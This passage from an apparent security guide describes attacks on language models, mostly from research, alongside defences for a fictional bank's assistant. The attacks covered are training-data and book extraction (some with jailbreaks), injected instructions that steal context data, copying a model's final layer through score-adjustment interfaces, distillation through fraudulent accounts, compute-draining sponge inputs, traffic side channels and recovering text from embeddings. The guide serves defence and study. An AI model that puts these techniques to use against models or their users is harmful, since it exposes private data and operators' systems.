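The researchers told OpenAI about their findings on 30 August 2023 and published them on 28 November. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reports that ChatGPT then began flagging such requests as a breach of its rules. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* explains that blocking one prompt doesn't remove the memorised text, which another prompt might recover. It recommends testing both the underlying model and the finished product, because training a model to behave as an assistant can hide what it has memorised.

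*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models. Cooper, a co-author, explains that one involved fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service, after which the model reproduced parts of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training.

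### Whole books, and fewer phone numbers

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue it (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter novel each model reproduced almost word for word in its best run.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed |
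|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures aren't a ranking. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. They notified the developers on 9 September 2025, and three months later the method still worked on some of the systems. All four models have successors, for which the percentages may be higher or lower.

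Another widely discussed claim, that fine-tuned models can reproduce 85–90% of a book, is much weaker. Cooper points out that the study behind it counted matches of only five words and combined them from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the text.

A famous novel may appear in training data many times, in whole or in quotations, while a private person's phone number may appear once, so tests on books provide little evidence about personal data. Among freely downloadable models, the clearest evidence on personal data comes from older ones. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-J, prompted 5,000 times with a blank email header, produced 374 real addresses from the Enron emails in its training data.

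In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested newer downloadable models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on web text containing email addresses, phone numbers and social media handles. The models completed some of these details correctly, even when the researchers translated the preceding text into another language. The results suggest that at least some of the text was in the models' training data, but the developers haven't confirmed this.

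Researchers have recovered personal data from the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and probably from more recent downloadable models. Ahmed and colleagues looked only for books, so their work doesn't show whether the commercial models of 2025 would have revealed private people's details.

### Leaks that don't come from training

If a chatbot reveals a customer's account number, the number may have come from the context window, or from an employee who gave it to an outside chatbot, rather than from the training data.

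| Where the data is | How it might leak | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The assistant puts one customer's number in a letter to another | Remove the data and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model |
| The context window | Software leaves the last customer's record in place for the next customer | Start a new window for each customer and load only that customer's record |
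| A chatbot supplier's records | An employee pastes a complaint into a public chatbot | Provide an approved service that limits storage, access and training |

When an employee pastes a letter into an outside chatbot, the letter leaves the bank. The supplier may store the conversation, and anyone who gets into the employee's account may be able to read it. If the supplier's terms allow it to train on conversations, the letter could also end up in the weights of a later model. Turning off training prevents this, but the supplier may still store the conversation.

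If Larkfield bans chatbots completely, employees may use them on their own phones instead. The bank would do better to offer an approved chatbot under a contract that forbids the supplier from training on the bank's data and requires it to delete that data after a short period. Software on work computers can warn employees when they are about to paste an account number into any other service. If somebody has already pasted one, the bank should ask that service's supplier to delete the conversation, and should change any passwords the conversation contained.

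Data in the context window needs separate protection, because an attacker can use an injected instruction to steal it even from a model that has memorised nothing. To find where a leaked account number came from, an investigator can ask the same question in an empty context window, with document search, saved memory and tools turned off. If the model gives the correct number again, the number almost certainly came from the weights. If it doesn't, the investigator may be able to find in the logs which record the software had loaded.

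### Comparing the remedies for memorisation

Nasr and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents made little difference to how much they could extract from a model called Pythia. They compared two versions, one of them trained after its developers had removed duplicate documents, and recovered about 1.3 million different memorised passages from each in a billion tokens of output. Removing duplicates takes little work and should still help, because repetition increases memorisation. But it doesn't remove a number that one document repeats many times. At Larkfield, each reply in an email thread may quote all the earlier messages, so the bank should delete the quoted text as well as duplicate letters.

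Redaction removes the secret itself, if the software can find it. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) searched the Pile, a public training set, and flagged about 1.3 million possible US phone numbers. Manual checks suggested that only about 280,000 were real. Email addresses were easier, and about 12.6 million of 16.4 million detections were real. These figures don't show how many real details the software missed. Larkfield can do better by searching for the names and numbers listed in its own customer records, but it will still miss misspelt names and unusual formats.

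An output filter checks what the assistant writes, so Larkfield's could block any account number that doesn't belong to the recipient. This is much more reliable than trying to recognise extraction prompts. But the filter might miss a number written in words, and would have trouble catching a memorised description of somebody's illness or divorce.

Differential privacy, the method that adds noise during training, also caps each example's influence on the weights. The formal guarantee is

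P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here A is the training process, D and D′ are two sets of training data that differ by one example, S is any set of possible results, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Epsilon (ε) measures how much that one example can affect the results. If we ignore δ, an ε of 1 means that including the example can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. An ε of 8 raises the limit to nearly 3,000 times, which is a very weak guarantee.

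Carlini and colleagues measured the tradeoff on their small model, using a planted nine-digit number. Test loss is the model's prediction error on new text, so lower is better.

| ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| 1 billion | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| No differential privacy | 1.17 | 31.0 |

With ε at 1.21, the error was 36% higher than without differential privacy, and training took 10 to 100 times as long. But even with ε at a billion, where the noise is too weak to guarantee anything, the measured exposure almost disappeared and the error rose by only 8%. A little noise may therefore be worthwhile, although a result from one tiny model doesn't show how noise would affect Larkfield's assistant. Without a low ε, the bank has no guarantee against a better attack.

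The guarantee covers one example at a time. If each letter is an example and a customer wrote 20, the limit for all 20 together is a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, when ε is 1. Larkfield knows who wrote each letter, so it can treat all of a customer's letters as one example, but it would then have to add more noise or train on less data.

The surest remedy is to keep secrets out of the training data. Larkfield fine-tuned its assistant mainly to teach it how the bank writes, and employees could teach it the same style with a few hundred letters about invented customers. When the assistant needs a real balance or account number, the software can look it up for that task. Nobody could then extract a real customer's letter from the fine-tuned weights, and the bank wouldn't have to retrain the model when a customer asks it to delete their data.

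## Protecting the model itself from copying, eavesdropping and overload

An attacker who can only send text to a model may still be able to copy part of it, extract text it has memorised or overload it. Other attacks require the attacker to see the model's network traffic, have a copy of its search index or run a program on the same processor.

### Copying a layer through the interface

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Its final layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which determines how likely each token is to come next. The hidden state is much shorter than the list of scores. In the first Llama models, for example, the hidden state has 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this difference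 to measure the size of models whose developers kept it secret.

Suppose a tiny model has two hidden numbers, a and b, and four tokens, whose scores are a, b, a + b and 2a − b.

| Prompt | Hidden numbers (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

The attacker sees only the scores. The scores for prompt 3 equal those for prompt 1 plus twice those for prompt 2, so they add nothing new, and neither would the scores for any other prompt. The number of rows that can't be built from the others is called the rank. Here the rank is two, so the attacker learns that the model has two hidden numbers.

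For a real model, the table of scores is Q = W × H, where W is the final layer and H holds the hidden states for all the prompts. If each hidden state has h numbers, the rank of Q can't exceed h, and with more than h varied prompts it normally equals h. Because of rounding errors, no row is an exact combination of others, so the researchers looked for a sharp drop in how much each extra dimension contributed. On five of six public models, their estimate of h was within one of the true value.

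The same calculation recovers the final layer, except for the coordinates the model uses for its hidden numbers. In the example, the attacker couldn't tell whether the hidden numbers were a and b or, say, a + b and a − b, because either pair could produce the same scores with a suitable final layer.

Commercial services didn't show every score. OpenAI's showed the five most probable tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could obtain scores for the whole vocabulary by raising a few tokens at a time.

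| OpenAI model | Hidden numbers | Cost of finding the size | Cost of copying the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the experiment in advance and confirmed the sizes, but asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models. The researchers didn't copy the final layers of those two models, to keep the weights secure. They see no obvious way to recover the rest of a model from its final layer, and no immediate practical use for the layer alone.

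OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. A service can stop users from adjusting scores and seeing them in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing the adjustments is a stronger defence, but some customers use them to control what the model writes. All the published attacks are research. However, a second team found the same flaw independently, so a criminal could have found it too.

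Larkfield has little to lose here, because anyone can download its original model and look up the size. The bank's assistant should still return only finished text, because customers have no use for token scores and hiding them makes membership inference harder.

### Training on a rival's answers

A competitor can imitate a model without having its weights by using distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions. The current dispute is about companies that allegedly distill a competitor's model in secret and against its terms of use.

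In February 2026, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, blamed such campaigns on foreign entities "principally based in China", according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026).

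In September, Anthropic extended the accusation to seven Chinese labs in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists Anthropic's figures for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
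| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be compared directly. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's daily average.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a broader accusation in a joint advisory that month. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

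The accusers are a competitor and a rival government, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. That makes it fairly credible that the traffic existed, but as EconoTimes points out, the disclosures don't measure how much it helped the Chinese models. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after the first versions of both, so it could have helped only with later versions.

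This trade can harm a bank even if nobody wants to copy its assistant. Anthropic says the resellers who supply Chinese labs often use stolen API keys, the passwords that let a company's software use a paid model. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept answers for training. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, and some customers' requests contained working passwords. If Larkfield rents a model, it should buy access directly from the developer or an established cloud company, under a contract that names everyone who will process its data.

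Developers can make a model harder to copy by showing less of the reasoning it writes before answering. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许 (2026) reports that Anthropic trained test models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A copy trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, so summaries make a copy worse, but it can still learn a lot from them.

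Anthropic has also added a classifier that blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, and stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the new methods have cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. This is the company's own estimate and may leave out copying the company didn't detect.

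These defences also burden honest customers. 许 reports that some developers had to change their software. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one request in 1,000, according to 许, but Anthropic still charges for blocked requests. Anthropic also gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by turning the copiers away. The US agencies recommend going further by subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. If a supplier wrongly suspected Larkfield, the bank would get worse answers without knowing it, so it should ask suppliers whether they do this.

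### Requests that use too much computing

An attacker can disrupt Larkfield's assistant by email. OWASP calls this risk unbounded consumption, a category that covers outages, unaffordable bills and copying a model through mass queries. The category rose from tenth place to sixth in OWASP's 2026 list, which gives practitioners' votes more weight than incident counts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP attributes the rise to the resources and costs needed to deal with the problem.

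A model has to run again for every token it writes, so counting requests isn't enough to control the load. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues designed inputs called sponge examples to make models use as much computation as possible. These raised energy use to between 10 and 200 times the normal level. Other researchers have hidden puzzles in web pages so that a reasoning model works on them before it answers the user's question. The answer can still be correct, so the user may notice only a delay.

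If a normal email costs Larkfield 2p to process and a hostile one costs 50 times as much, 500 hostile emails cost £500, the same as 25,000 normal ones. OWASP advises limiting how many requests each source can make in a given time. Larkfield should also limit the tokens, tool calls and running time for each task, and pass unfinished tasks to an employee. Some long but genuine complaints will reach those limits, adding to the staff's work.

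An attacker could use up a single daily spending limit and leave every customer without an assistant, so the bank should have one allowance for signed-in customers and another for email from strangers.

The published sponge examples come from researchers, but criminals do use models at other people's expense. Anthropic describes attackers who stole an API key from one victim and used it for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. Larkfield should set a spending limit for each key and an alert for sudden increases in use.

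### Learning the subject of an encrypted conversation

Encryption hides the words of a chatbot's reply, but not their length or timing. Many chatbots stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. An encrypted piece of text is as long as the original plus a constant, so anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider, a government or somebody on the same café Wi-Fi, can record a sequence of sizes and delays.

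McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this is enough to reveal the subject of a conversation. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and asked 28 commercial models each one 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted replies and trained classifiers to recognise the subject. They then tested the classifiers on versions of the question left out of training.

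The score combines the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct with the share of relevant conversations it finds. Guessing would score about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Google's Gemini models scored 82–84%, and Amazon's Nova models 71–78%.

The researchers also projected that, for those same 17 models, an eavesdropper could find 5–20% of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned that topic. The projection is uncertain, and McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise caution about it. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had set off an alarm, the true false alarm rate could be as high as one in 3,900, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an eavesdropper monitoring a million conversations might find 20 of the 100 relevant ones and wrongly flag about 256 others. However, the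 researchers tested only single questions, and a longer conversation might reveal more.

They tried three fixes. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was vulnerable and benefited less from the fixes than most models did.

| Fix | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each piece (padding) | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
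| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The reply appears in bursts |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The scores still look high, but when the subject is rare, a small increase in false alarms makes the attack much less useful. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes current versions of the attack impractical. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, while some other providers declined or didn't reply. The researchers cite no case of anyone using the attack outside research, but a victim couldn't notice it because the eavesdropper only listens.

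Related attacks can reveal more than the subject of a conversation. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Weiss and colleagues, who used the lengths of individual tokens to reconstruct plausible wording for a reply. Another attack relies on a cache that several customers share. A service may answer faster if somebody has recently asked a similar question, so an attacker can test guesses about other people's questions by timing the replies. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this, but the service then has to repeat more work.

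Larkfield's simplest protection is to turn off streaming, since a draft email doesn't have to appear word by word. An eavesdropper would then see only the reply's total length and how long it took, but employees would wait several seconds before seeing anything. If the bank uses an outside chatbot that streams its replies, it should ask the supplier whether they are padded.

### Recovering text from search vectors

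Larkfield's assistant searches its letters using a vector, or embedding, for each passage. Each vector is a list of several hundred numbers that must capture the passage's content for the search to work. A company might still store its vectors less carefully than the letters themselves, because the numbers look meaningless.

John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University showed in 2023 that software can recover text from stolen vectors. Their program guesses the passage, computes the guess's vector, compares it with the stolen one and corrects the guess, repeating this many times. It recovered about nine in ten short passages of 32 tokens word for word. The attacker needs the stored vectors and a way to compute new ones with the same embedding model. Longer passages are harder to recover exactly, but an attacker may need only part of the text, such as a name and a diagnosis.

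Larkfield's main control should be to keep the vectors behind the same access rules and encryption as the letters, which costs little if the bank already protects the letters well. The bank should also delete a letter's vectors along with the letter. Adding noise to the vectors makes the text harder to recover, but too much makes the search worse.

The published recoveries were done in laboratories. A real one would be hard to recognise, because the thief could do it on another computer and the bank would see only that someone had copied a database.

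### Memory faults on shared graphics processors

Some attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same graphics processor as the model. In one, called Rowhammer, the program reads certain rows of memory so often that the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another user.

Changing a single bit can make one of a model's weights so large that it overwhelms the calculations that use it. In a common 16-bit format, for example, one changed bit can turn 0.5 into 32,768.

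Researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated this in 2025 with an attack they called GPUHammer, in a laboratory and on one type of Nvidia processor. They changed one bit in models that classify images, and accuracy fell from about 80% to less than 1%. Those models are much smaller than a language model, so the result doesn't show how easily the attack would ruin Larkfield's assistant.

Nvidia recommends turning on error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs single changed bits. This slowed models by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory on the processor the researchers tested. Larkfield can also avoid the attack by not sharing a processor with strangers. That costs nothing extra on the bank's own computers, but on a rented service it may mean paying for a whole processor.

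Comparing file hashes won't detect this attack, because the fault is in the processor's memory and the file on disk hasn't changed. Larkfield could instead have the running assistant answer a few fixed questions every hour, and reload the model if the answers suddenly get worse.
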